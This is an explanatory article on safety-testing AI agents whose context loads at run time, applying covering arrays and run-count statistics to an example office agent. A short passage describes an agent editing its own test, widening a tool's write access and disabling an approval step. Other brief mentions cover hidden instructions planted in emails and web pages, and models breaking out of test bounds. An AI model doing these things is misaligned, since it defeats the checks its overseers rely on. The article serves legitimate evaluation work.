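# Testing the safety of AI agents whose context is assembled at run time

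## What an agent's context contains and how it is assembled

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. Software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which chooses again until the task is done. Companies use agents to write programs, answer correspondence and search internal records, often with nobody watching each step. Evaluators therefore test agents for safety, typically by giving them tasks and checking whether they break any of a list of rules.

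The software around the model assembles its context as the agent works, from instructions, tool descriptions, stored procedures and notes from earlier tasks. This makes testing hard, because a model that acts safely with one combination of these may act unsafely with another, and even a modest agent has more possible combinations than anyone can try. Evaluators have to choose which ones to test and then judge how far the results apply to the rest.

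### The model and its harness

On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. It keeps nothing between calls and cannot open a file. The harness is the software around the model that makes up for these limits by assembling the model's input, offering tools and carrying out actions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the word in this sense for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, whose users can switch between several models inside the same harness. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) exclude the model's weights and training data from the harness, along with the environment the agent works on, such as the program it is repairing. They concede that the boundary is not sharp, since developers now do part of a model's training inside particular harnesses.

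The context is all the text the model receives at one step. The context window is the context's maximum length, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. For recent Claude models, the limit is a million tokens.

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight functional components. One of their tests for treating two functions as separate is whether each can fail while the other works. Sandboxing and permissions pass this test. For example, a process can stay inside its sandbox and still delete files there that nobody authorised it to touch. The table lists the eight components, and its last column uses Claude Code's documentation to show what can change while an agent is working.

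| Functional component | What it covers | Changes during a run of Claude Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | Splitting up the task, ordering the steps, stopping | In part: the loop stays the same, but the model can start helper agents |
| Context and memory | What the model receives and what the harness keeps for later | At every step |
| Tool and action interfaces | The available actions, and how model output becomes action | Yes: full tool descriptions load on demand |
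| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | Yes: rules and skills load as the work reaches them |
| Sandboxing | Technical limits on files, network and processes | Normally fixed, though a change of settings can alter it |
| Permission model | Which actions go ahead, need approval or are forbidden | Yes: users switch modes, and a skill can pre-approve tools |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on output, records of behaviour | Sometimes: a skill can add automatic checks |
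| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries, time limits | Normally fixed |

The harness is normally fixed, but programming agents can now edit parts of their own. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval step for that tool. No single edit would necessarily look alarming. The researchers' evidence for the eight-part division comes from programming agents, and they call it a hypothesis that the division applies to other work.

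A tester needs a finer unit than these eight functions. From here on, "component" has the narrower meaning of one separately loadable part of the context or harness, such as the email tool or a single rule file. A configuration is the set of components in force at a given moment, with their settings. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first input to last action.

### One run, step by step

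Anthropic's *Explore the context window* (May 2026 version) describes a session in which a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a login bug. Before the programmer types anything, the harness has put about 7,850 tokens into the context. More than half of that is the system prompt, 4,200 tokens of core instructions that the user never sees. The rest consists of notes from earlier sessions (680 tokens), facts about the computer and folder (280), the names of external tools (120), one-line descriptions of skills (450), and a personal and a project instruction file (2,120 together). The programmer's request adds 45 tokens, roughly half a percent of what the model then receives. These figures are representative, and the system prompt has since shrunk for some models. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu says that each model now gets its own system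 prompt and that the newest models use one that is 80% shorter.

An instruction fragment is a piece of the system prompt, or a rule file, that the harness includes only under certain conditions. In the login-bug session, the harness adds a rule about interface conventions (380 tokens) when the agent opens a file in a matching folder, and later adds a rule about testing (290 tokens) when the agent opens a test file. The programmer sees a one-line notice for each rule but not its text. Claude Code adds later rule files to earlier ones instead of replacing them. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* warns that if two of them conflict, the model may follow either one arbitrarily.

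OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives a simpler rule for Codex, its programming agent. The harness collects instruction files once per run, starting with the user's general file and then going from the project's top folder down to the working folder. A tester can therefore list these files before the run starts, whereas in Claude Code the list depends partly on which files the agent opens.

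Claude Code initially lists external tools by name only. A tool's full description, including the inputs it accepts, loads when the model searches for it. Skills load in a similar way. A skill is a stored file of instructions for one kind of task, such as releasing a new version of a program. At the start, the model receives only each skill's name and a short description. When a request appears to match a skill, the model calls for it and the harness loads the full text into the context. Anthropic's *Skills overview* describes the same sequence for the company's general-purpose products, where each skill takes up about 100 tokens of context until a request matches it.

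According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code*, the model may load the wrong skill or miss a useful one if skill descriptions are vague or overlap. Skills can also affect each other without being loaded. Codex limits its list of skills to roughly 2% of the context window and shortens the descriptions when many skills are installed, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*. Installing an unrelated skill can therefore leave the model with less information for choosing among the others.

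A loaded skill can also change more than the text. By the rules in Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, it can:

- let the agent use listed tools without asking the user;
- take other tools away;
- switch to a different model for the rest of the turn;
- register hooks, which are scripts or other checks that the harness runs automatically at set events.

The tool permissions lapse when the user sends the next message. The hooks and the skill's text stay for the rest of the session, though the harness may drop the text to save space. The permissions apply even in an unattended run in a folder that the user has never marked as trusted, so anyone who writes a skill into a shared project can expand the actions the agent can take there without asking permission. If Claude Code fetches skills from a user's online account, it checks for changes about every ten minutes during active work and can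 add, update or remove a skill mid-session.

Memory is text that an agent keeps from earlier tasks and retrieves in later ones. In Claude Code, the model writes this text, which can include corrections from the user, working preferences, deadlines, and where to find things. The feature is on by default. At the start of each session, the harness loads an index file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and the model opens the longer notes when it needs them. Other agents use a retriever, a search program that finds stored entries similar to the current request. Either way, two copies of an agent that start out identical will differ after a month of work for different people.

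The context then grows as the agent works. While fixing the login bug, the agent takes in about 8,700 tokens of file contents, search results and test output, more than the harness loaded at the start. Much of what an agent reads this way is web pages, emails and shared documents written by strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in them.

When the context window is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a step that Anthropic calls compaction. The system prompt is kept, and Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file and the memory index from disk. Rules tied to particular folders are lost until the agent next reads a matching file. Claude Code restores skills starting with the most recent, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total, so an agent that has used six long skills loses the oldest. The summary may also omit an instruction that the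 user gave early in the conversation. An agent told not to touch the client archive could therefore lose that instruction partway through a run, even though nobody withdrew it.

### What a single-prompt evaluation samples

A single-prompt evaluation sends the bare model one prompt under a fixed configuration and scores the reply. For example, the tester might ask for help emptying a stranger's bank account and count a refusal as safe. These tests are cheap enough to run with thousands of different requests, but the model never has tools, skills or memory, and its system prompt is either absent or always the same. Even a very precise score therefore applies to only one configuration. It may or may not predict what the same model does with a shell and a client's rule only partly retained in its memory. Some experiments test this by repeating chat requests with real tools attached.

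Gertler and colleagues argue that a test result describes a model and its harness together. They cite a test of 50 mobile-app programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Those scores represent one task and six tasks, which are too few to make the ratio reliable. A second comparison, on a test of reproducing published research, also found a gap between harnesses. GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with a harness built for the purpose and 6.7% with a general one.

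OpenAI reported a preliminary finding that its models' measured tendency to break into systems outside the bounds of a test could fall more than a hundredfold under the production harness and system prompt, compared with its research set-up. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so we can't tell from this figure which of them made the difference.

### An office agent with ten components

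To see the size of the problem, suppose a firm runs an office agent with ten components, each either on or off.

| Kind | Components | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | email, files, shell, payments | The firm, or the tester, before the run |
| Instruction fragments | be brief; do not ask for confirmation; client policy | The firm for the first two; the harness adds the client policy when the agent opens a client's folder |
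| Skills | publish a document; tidy a folder | The model, by matching the request to a description |
| Memory | one store of notes from earlier tasks | The firm switches it on; a retriever picks the entries |

The shell lets the agent run commands directly on the computer. A skill counts as on when its full text is in the context, and memory counts as on when the agent can read and write its notes.

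Ten components that can each be on or off give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. Each additional component doubles the number, so twenty give more than a million. Some failures may also occur only when several components are loaded together. For example, the tidying skill might lead the agent to delete old drafts. If the agent also has the shell, it can delete a whole folder in one command, and if it has been instructed not to ask for confirmation, nobody sees the command before it runs. A tester who switches on only one of these three components at a time would miss this failure.

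The count of 1,024 leaves out the order in which skills load, the contents of memory, and the user's request. If both skills are on, either may have loaded first, so the 256 configurations with both skills become 512 and the total rises to 1,280. Half of those have memory on. If the memory store could be in any of twenty states, the total rises to 640 + 640 × 20 = 13,440. Fifty different user requests bring it to 672,000, even with a single run of each. Testers of conventional software faced the same problem long ago and addressed it with covering arrays, which are short lists of configurations that include every combination of a few settings at least once.

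Such a list assumes that the tester can set each component, but the last column of the table shows which components break this assumption. A tester can remove the payments tool and be certain that it is gone. The tester can also install the tidying skill, but the model may load it halfway through the run or not at all. Similarly, the tester can store a memory entry, but the retriever may find it late or not at all.

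One option is to let the selection happen and record it. Claude Code has a hook that logs which instruction files load, when and why, and Gertler and colleagues want a standard record of such changes for every harness. But the tidying skill loads when the task looks like tidying, so runs with and without the skill also differ in their tasks. If the runs with the skill contain more deletions, the skill may be the cause, or the tasks may have involved more deleting.

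The other option is to force the component on. A Claude Code user can call a skill by typing its name, and a tester can do the same on every task and compare the results with matched runs without the skill. This isolates the skill's effect. However, it also produces configurations that may be rare in real use, such as the tidying skill loaded for a payment request, and it skips the selection step, where a badly worded description can also cause harm. A tester who wants to measure both a skill's effect and how often it is loaded has to run the agent both ways.

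## Covering arrays: testing every small combination in few tests

A covering array of strength t is a list of test configurations that includes every combination of values of any t components at least once. At strength two, which testers call pairwise testing, the list includes every combination of values for each pair of components. Testers of conventional software use covering arrays because most recorded program failures depend on only a few settings at a time, so covering all the small combinations can expose most failures with far fewer tests than trying every configuration.

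Any two of the office agent's ten components have four combinations of settings: both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on. Ten components form 45 pairs, so pairwise testing has to cover 45 × 4 = 180 combinations. Each test sets all ten components at once, so it covers 45 combinations, one for each pair. Six tests are enough to cover all 180.

### Six tests for the office agent

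In the array below, 1 means on and 0 means off. "No-ask" is the instruction not to ask for confirmation, and "Client" is the client policy.

| Test | Email | Files | Shell | Payments | Brief | No-ask | Client | Publish | Tidy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
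| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The shell and the no-ask instruction, for example, are both on in tests 1 and 5 and both off in tests 4 and 6. In test 2 the shell is on and the instruction is off, and in test 3 the reverse is true.

The array covers the other 44 pairs too, because of how it is built. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which comes from the mathematicians Kleitman and Spencer. Test 1 switches everything on, which covers "both on" for every pair. Each component is then on in exactly two of the other five tests, and no two components get the same two. So for any two components, at least one test has the first on and the second off, and at least one has the reverse. Together, two components are on in at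 most four of the five tests, so at least one test has both off. There are ten ways to choose two tests out of five, one for each component.

The guarantee covers only pairs. In the failure from the previous section, the tidying skill, the shell and the no-ask instruction together let the agent delete a folder unseen. Test 1 has all three on, but it also has the client policy on, which might forbid the deletion and hide the problem. No test has the tidying skill and the shell on with the client policy off. The six tests cover 660 of the 960 three-way requirements, or 69%. This percentage is worth calculating for any test list, however the tester made it. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared 295,624 test lists for open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations covered was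 a valid predictor of how well a list detected faults.

A failed test also doesn't show which components caused the failure. Suppose only test 5 fails, and a pair of settings caused the failure. Any pair that also occurs in a passing test can't be the cause, which rules out 30 of the 45 pairs in test 5. The remaining 15 include the no-ask instruction without the client policy, and the shell without the file tool. The tester needs more runs to find out which of the 15 is responsible. This elimination also assumes that a configuration that passes once would always pass, which is often false for an agent.

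### How the number of tests grows

For on/off components at strength two, mathematicians know the exact size of the smallest array. Serra and colleagues explain that N tests can cover up to C(N−1, ⌈N/2⌉) components, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up.

| Tests | Most on/off components covered pairwise |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
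| 7 | 15 |
| 8 | 35 |
| 10 | 126 |
| 12 | 462 |
| 20 | 92,378 |

Each component has a column in the array with N entries, one per test, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Two components can't have identical columns, because then one would never be on while the other was off. They can't have opposite columns either, because then they would never be on together. When N is even, any set of columns that avoids both problems is a pairwise array if each column has equally many ones and zeros. With six tests, there are C(6, 3) = 20 such balanced columns. They form ten opposite pairs, and the tester can use one column from each pair, so six tests are enough for ten components.

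Each extra test roughly doubles the number of components that can be covered, so the number of tests grows logarithmically with the number of components. An agent with twenty on/off components has more than a million configurations but needs only eight tests for pairwise coverage.

Higher strength requires many more tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the general rule that the number of tests at strength t is proportional to vᵗ log n, for n components with v values each. Any array needs at least vᵗ tests, because t components have vᵗ combinations of values and each combination needs its own test. For ten on/off components, the guide gives a three-way array with 13 tests. For a panel of 34 switches, with about 17 billion settings, it reports 33 tests at strength three and 85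 at strength four.

The number of configurations grows faster when components have more values. The guide's example is an Android phone with nine settings, each with three to five values, for a total of 172,800 configurations.

| Strength | Tests for the phone | Share of all configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 137 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 625 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 2,532 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 9,168 | 5.3% |

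This is a problem for agents, because some of their components have many values. If the office agent's memory can be off or in any of twenty states, and users can make fifty different requests, then covering every combination of the two takes at least 21 × 50 = 1,050 tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei recommend keeping to at most eight or ten values per component, usually by grouping values that should behave alike. The tester might sort the memory states into three groups, plus "off", and the requests into eight kinds, which lowers the minimum to 4 × 8 = 32 tests. This assumes that any memory state in a group can stand for all the others.

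### Building a list one component at a time

For larger problems, testers use software that builds small arrays, though not always the smallest possible. One popular family of algorithms, called in-parameter-order, starts with every combination of values for the first two components and then adds the other components one by one. For each new component, the algorithm goes through the existing tests and, in each one, gives the component the value that covers the most new pairs. It then adds tests for any pairs still missing.

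This example applies the procedure to four of the office agent's components. The shell and the no-ask instruction alone need four tests. The algorithm then adds the tidying skill. In test 1, either value covers two new pairs, so it picks "on". In test 2, "off" covers two new pairs and "on" only one, so it picks "off". In the same way, it picks "off" for test 3 and "on" for test 4, which covers all the pairs among these three components without an extra test.

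Adding memory is harder. The algorithm chooses "on" for test 1 and "off" for test 2. Test 3 is a tie, which it breaks with "off". In test 4, "on" covers two new pairs and "off" covers one, so it picks "on". Two pairs are still missing: memory on without the tidying skill, and the tidying skill on without memory. These need different memory settings, so the algorithm adds a test for each.

| Test | Shell | No-ask | Tidy | Memory |
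|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | on | off | off | off |
| 3 | off | on | off | off |
| 4 | off | off | on | on |
| 5 | either | either | off | on |
| 6 | either | either | on | off |

By the exact bound, five tests are enough for four components, so the algorithm has used one too many. Choosing "off" in tests 3 and 4 would have left three missing pairs that fit into a single test, but the algorithm doesn't look that far ahead. The "either" entries are still useful, because a tester worried about unseen deletions can set the shell and the no-ask instruction to "on" in test 6 and try the dangerous combination with memory off, without adding a test.

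### Forbidden combinations and loading order

Some configurations can't exist. Suppose the harness loads the tidying skill only if the agent has the file tool. Test 6 of the ten-component array breaks this rule. Deleting that test would lose other pairs, such as payments without email, which no other test covers. Switching on the file tool in test 6 makes it valid but loses two pairs: payments without files, and neither files nor the no-ask instruction. A seventh test can cover both.

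It is better to give the software any constraints at the start. In one of the NIST guide's examples, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei tell their tool that Internet Explorer runs only on Windows, and the list shrinks from ten tests to nine. But constraints can also make the smallest array harder to find. Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest pairwise array is easy for unconstrained on/off components but NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

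For agents, I would distinguish between combinations that the harness prevents and ones that merely make little sense.

If a skill can load without its tool, the agent may improvise, for example by deleting files through the shell. A rule that excludes this configuration from the tests would hide the failure.

An ordinary covering array also ignores the order in which components load. Order can matter, for instance because Claude Code restores the most recently used skills first when it shortens a long conversation. A sequence covering array is a list of orderings in which any t events occur in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. For t = 2, two tests are always enough: any ordering and its reverse. For t = 3 and four events, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give a list of six orderings instead of the full 24. With the office agent's components filled in, it looks like this:

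| Test | Loads first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | publish | memory note | tidy | client policy |
| 2 | tidy | publish | client policy | memory note |
| 3 | tidy | memory note | client policy | publish |
| 4 | client policy | publish | tidy | memory note |
| 5 | client policy | memory note | tidy | publish |
| 6 | memory note | publish | client policy | tidy |

Any three of the four items, such as the two skills and the client policy, appear in all six possible orders, one per test. Longer lists of events need few extra tests. Ten events have 3,628,800 orderings, but 14 tests cover every order of any three events, and 44 tests do the same for a hundred events.

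Real systems usually rule out some orders. The guide describes a test of a laptop system with eight steps, such as starting the computer, opening a program and connecting five devices. Of the 40,320 possible orders, about 7,000 were valid and meaningfully different. The testers adapted a standard list by hand and ended up with 19 tests. An agent tester would face similar limits, and would also have to make each component load at the right moment.

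### The evidence from software failures

The strength needed depends on how many conditions must combine to trigger real failures, which can't be calculated. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. For each failure, they counted the conditions that had to hold together to trigger it. For example, if a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the count is two.

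They compared the results with earlier studies of medical device recalls, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The NIST guide later added network security software. The table gives the percentage of failures that a given number of conditions or fewer could trigger.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
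| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Pairwise testing would therefore have been nearly sufficient for the medical devices, but would have missed 38% of the failures in the network software. None of the failures needed more than six conditions. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more, a pattern it calls the interaction rule. The page describes testing at strengths four to six as "effectively exhaustive", but notes that such testing can't guarantee finding every defect.

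Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. Some browser and server reports didn't make clear which conditions were necessary, so the researchers may have counted too many. A bias toward counting too few seems more worrying to me.

Users rarely trigger a failure that needs seven conditions, so it may never reach a database of reports. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei write that as developers fix the simple failures, those that remain may involve more variables.

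### Why language models may differ

The way conventional programs branch helps explain the pattern. A program might run some code only "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300". Kuhn, Kacker and Lei looked at 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software and found that 74% involved a single variable and 94% at most two. When a fault is in code that runs only under such a condition, the program's other settings often don't affect whether it appears.

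A language model's actions don't come from readable branches like these. Any part of its context can influence any word of its output, so nothing in its design limits a failure to two or three components. Agent failures might still follow the interaction rule in practice, but the software studies can't establish that.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also limited their argument to software whose variables have a small set of discrete values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Agents meet neither condition, because most of an agent's components are free text and its run is a long sequence of events. The array has a single value, "on", for the no-ask instruction, but a firm could write "do not ask for confirmation" or "only interrupt the user if something is urgent", and the model might treat these differently. A tester can add several wordings as separate values, but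 no list of wordings is complete, and two instructions with ten wordings each need at least 100 pairwise tests.

An agent can also pass on one run and fail on the next with the same configuration. A standard covering array may include a combination only once, which is enough for a program that always behaves the same way but may not be enough for an agent.

### Covering arrays and related methods in AI

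Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI models, mostly to see whether small changes in the input alter the answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) used the six-row sequence array above to reorder the answer options in multiple-choice questions from eight subjects. They gave the questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. At least one of the six reorderings changed the model's choice on 21% of the marketing questions and 98% of the algebra questions.

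For four subjects, the researchers also tried all 23 reorderings. The six from the array found between 78% and 100% of the questions that the full set exposed. This is a good result for about a quarter of the work, but the study didn't compare the array with six random orderings, so it is hard to say how much the array itself contributed. The model also got only 21% of the algebra questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing, and sometimes gave different answers to the same ordering, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with order. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that arrays for language models may need to include each combination more than once.

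Another approach is to test the small combinations and predict the results of the large ones. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) does this for four image tasks and one text task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The paper's tool applies changes such as blur, brightness or typing errors at several levels of severity. With three kinds of change and six levels each, counting "none" as a level, there are 216 configurations. The tool runs the 91 that involve at most two changes and trains a statistical model on the results to predict accuracy for the other 125.

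If the changes acted independently, multiplying the model's accuracy under each change would give its accuracy under all of them. A model that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its answers correct under three separate changes would keep about 50% under all three. TestifAI's statistical model can also learn from pairs of changes that depart from this rule. Its predictions for combinations of three and four changes had an overall error below 7%, and it needed 60–80% fewer model calls than full testing. The errors were larger in some cases, reaching about 11 percentage points when all three changes were severe.

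This is some evidence that testers can learn a lot about larger combinations from pairs, at least for average accuracy. But safety testers often care about rare, harmful actions, which an average can hide. Arif and colleagues also warn that the tool may go wrong when three changes together have an effect that no pair reveals. The tool differs from a covering array in that it runs every pair separately, with the other changes absent, whereas an array includes many pairs in each test.

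The one study here that looks for individual failures has less encouraging results. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, changing the image and the wording of the question together in 400 ways. It used only questions that a model had answered correctly under each change on its own. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models still failed 26–29% of these questions under at least one joint change, even though they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual joint tests. About 90% of the failures recurred on a second run, so randomness explains little of this.

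Wan and Wang then asked how many of the affected questions a tester could find with 25 joint tests per question. Pairwise covering arrays found 53–57%. Starting with the strongest changes found 65–68%, and an order learned from failures in other models found about 80%. One likely reason the arrays found fewer is that each failure depended on four things: the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the wording change. A pairwise array covers every combination of any two of these, but only a small part of the four-way combinations. For agents, this suggests using some of the tests on configurations that look dangerous or have caused failures in other models, rather than relying on an array alone.

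None of these studies tests agent safety. Their models answered questions or classified inputs, and had no tools that could do harm. No published study appears to have used a covering array to choose configurations for a safety test of an agent. Existing measures of test coverage for agents can be much weaker than pairwise coverage. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether an update has made an agent worse, defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that the agent uses at least once during testing. A single run in which the office agent used all four tools would score 100%, but it would not show what happens when one of them is missing.

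Two studies of task performance come closer. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) ran 167 configurations of a system that looks up documents before answering, chosen to estimate the effects of all 28 pairs of its eight settings. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) varied four on/off components of a programming agent and ran eight of the 16 combinations, plus a few extra ones. The researchers chose the eight to estimate each component's effect without confusing it with the effect of a pair. Those eight also happen to contain every on/off combination of any three components exactly once, which makes them a covering array of strength three. The study measured how well the agent did its task, but recording unsafe actions in the same runs would have made it a small safety test of the kind that is still missing.

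## How many runs are needed when failures are random

*Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) points out that the standard definition of a covering array assumes a faulty combination fails every time. An agent may fail only occasionally. If the shell and the tidying skill together lead the office agent to delete a folder in one run out of twenty, a single run of a row that contains both has a 95% chance of passing.

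In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a programming agent on four scientific tasks under 432 configurations, five times each. In 42% of cases, the agent finished the task in some runs but not in others. Results vary even with the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, set to zero. At that setting, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the overall score varied between repeats with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points.

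Safety results vary between runs too. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 110 ordinary office requests, such as scheduling a meeting about an employee's departure without revealing it in a shared calendar. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe in all five runs on 9.1% of the tasks, and in at least one run on 51.8%. On about 43% of the tasks, then, it was safe in some runs and unsafe in others, so a single run could have given either result.

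### The chance of seeing one failure

If a combination fails with probability p in each run, n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that probability must be 5% or less. With p = 5%, n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs in which both components are present. Evaluators often use far fewer. BARC-Bench uses five runs per task, which gives a 23% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used ten runs per scenario and model, which gives a 40% chance.

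In the six-row array from the previous section, only test 1 has both the shell and the tidying skill on. The tester doesn't know this pair is the faulty one, and each of the six rows contains 15 pair combinations that appear in no other row. Each row therefore needs 59 runs, or 354 in total.

A simpler method is to switch each component on or off by a separate coin toss before every run. Both components are then on in a quarter of the runs, so the chance of a failure in each run is 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.9875 = 238.2, or 239 runs.

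The third option is an orthogonal array, which *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) defines as an array in which every combination appears equally often, not just at least once. An orthogonal array for ten on/off components can have twelve rows, with each combination of settings for any two components appearing in exactly three of them. Repeating each row twenty times takes 240 runs, including 60 with any given pair of components both on.

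| Design | Runs with a given pair both on | Runs for a 5% failure caused by a pair | Runs for a 5% failure caused by three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-row array, repeated | At least 1 in 6 | 354 | No number is enough for some triples |
| Random draws | About 1 in 4 | 239 | 478 |
| Balanced twelve-row array, repeated | 1 in 4 | 240 | Up to 708 |

The smallest array needs the most runs here because it minimises the number of different configurations, not the total number of runs. A pair has four combinations of settings, so the best a design can do for all of them is to include each in a quarter of the runs. The six-row array includes half of them in only a sixth of the runs. Switching configurations takes almost no effort in software, so there is little reason to limit their number.

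If a failure requires three components to be on together, a random draw includes all three an eighth of the time. A 5% failure rate with all three on then becomes 0.625% per run, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes 478 runs (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99375). The twelve-row array includes every three-way combination, but some appear in only one row. In the worst case, each row must therefore be run 59 times to give the same chance, for a total of 59 × 12 = 708 runs.

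Random draws also make the client policy less likely to mask the problem. If the policy forbids the deletion, all 59 repeats of test 1 will pass, but in random draws the policy is off in about half of the runs that have both the shell and the tidying skill.

Rarer failures take more runs to detect. If a pair of components fails in 1% of the runs where both are on, testers need 299 of those runs, or 1,197 random draws, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

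### When no run fails

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If n runs all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Drug researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age.

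For the office agent, the subgroups are the runs that contain a particular combination. Suppose 240 randomly drawn configurations all pass.

| Runs considered | Number | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 240 | 1.25% |
| Shell on | About 120 | 2.5% |
| Shell and tidying skill on | About 60 | 5% |
| Shell, tidying skill and no-ask on | About 30 | 10% |

The 1.25% limit applies to the average over all configurations. An agent that always failed in one of its 1,024 configurations and never in the others would have an average failure rate of 0.1%, well within the limit, but a firm that used only that configuration would see the agent fail on every run.

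### Measuring an interaction

Seeing a failure doesn't show that the combination caused it, since the agent might fail equally often with only one of the components. To find out, the tester has to compare failure rates. Suppose they are:

| | Shell off | Shell on |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying skill off | 2% | 4% |
| Tidying skill on | 3% | 15% |

The shell adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate without the skill and 12 with it. The interaction is the difference, 12 − 2 = 10 points, or equivalently 15 − 3 − 4 + 2. If the effects added up, the agent would fail in 5% of runs with both components on instead of 15%, so the interaction accounts for 10 extra failures per hundred runs.

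Researchers sometimes measure interaction on a multiplicative scale instead of an additive one. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines both, and they can give different results. Suppose the failure rate is 2% with neither component, 4% with one, 6% with the other and 12% with both. One component doubles the risk, the other triples it, and together they multiply it by six, so there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale. On the additive scale, the separate increases predict a rate of 8%, so there is an interaction of 4 percentage points. The additive scale suits safety testing better because it reflects the number of harmful runs.

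Interactions need larger samples than single effects because they include the chance errors in all four rates at full weight. The shell's average effect uses the same rates at half weight, so its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is half as large. With 100 runs in each of the four cells, the standard error is 2.3 points for the shell's average effect and 4.6 points for the interaction. The interaction's 95% confidence interval is then about 1 to 19 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points takes about 1,320 runs in total, while the same precision for the shell's average effect takes about 330. The 240 runs that would probably reveal a 5% failure are far too few to measure this interaction, because they would leave a margin of about 12 points either way.

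*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) reaches its factor of 16 by also assuming that the interaction is half the size of the single effect, which quadruples the required sample again. In a table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the total sample size rises from 664 to 2,656 and then to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks. In the office example, the interaction is easier to detect because it is larger than the average effect of either the shell (7 points) or the skill (6 points). The main worry in safety testing is components that are nearly harmless separately but dangerous together, and detecting these takes fewer runs than the factor of 16 suggests.

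### False alarms and judging errors

A tester who checks all 45 pairs for an interaction at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms even if no pair interacts. If the 45 checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 90%. The tester can require stronger evidence for each pair by dividing the 5% by 45, but this roughly doubles the number of runs needed for the same chance of finding a real interaction. It often takes fewer runs to use the first round only to pick the few most suspicious pairs, then test those again with fresh runs.

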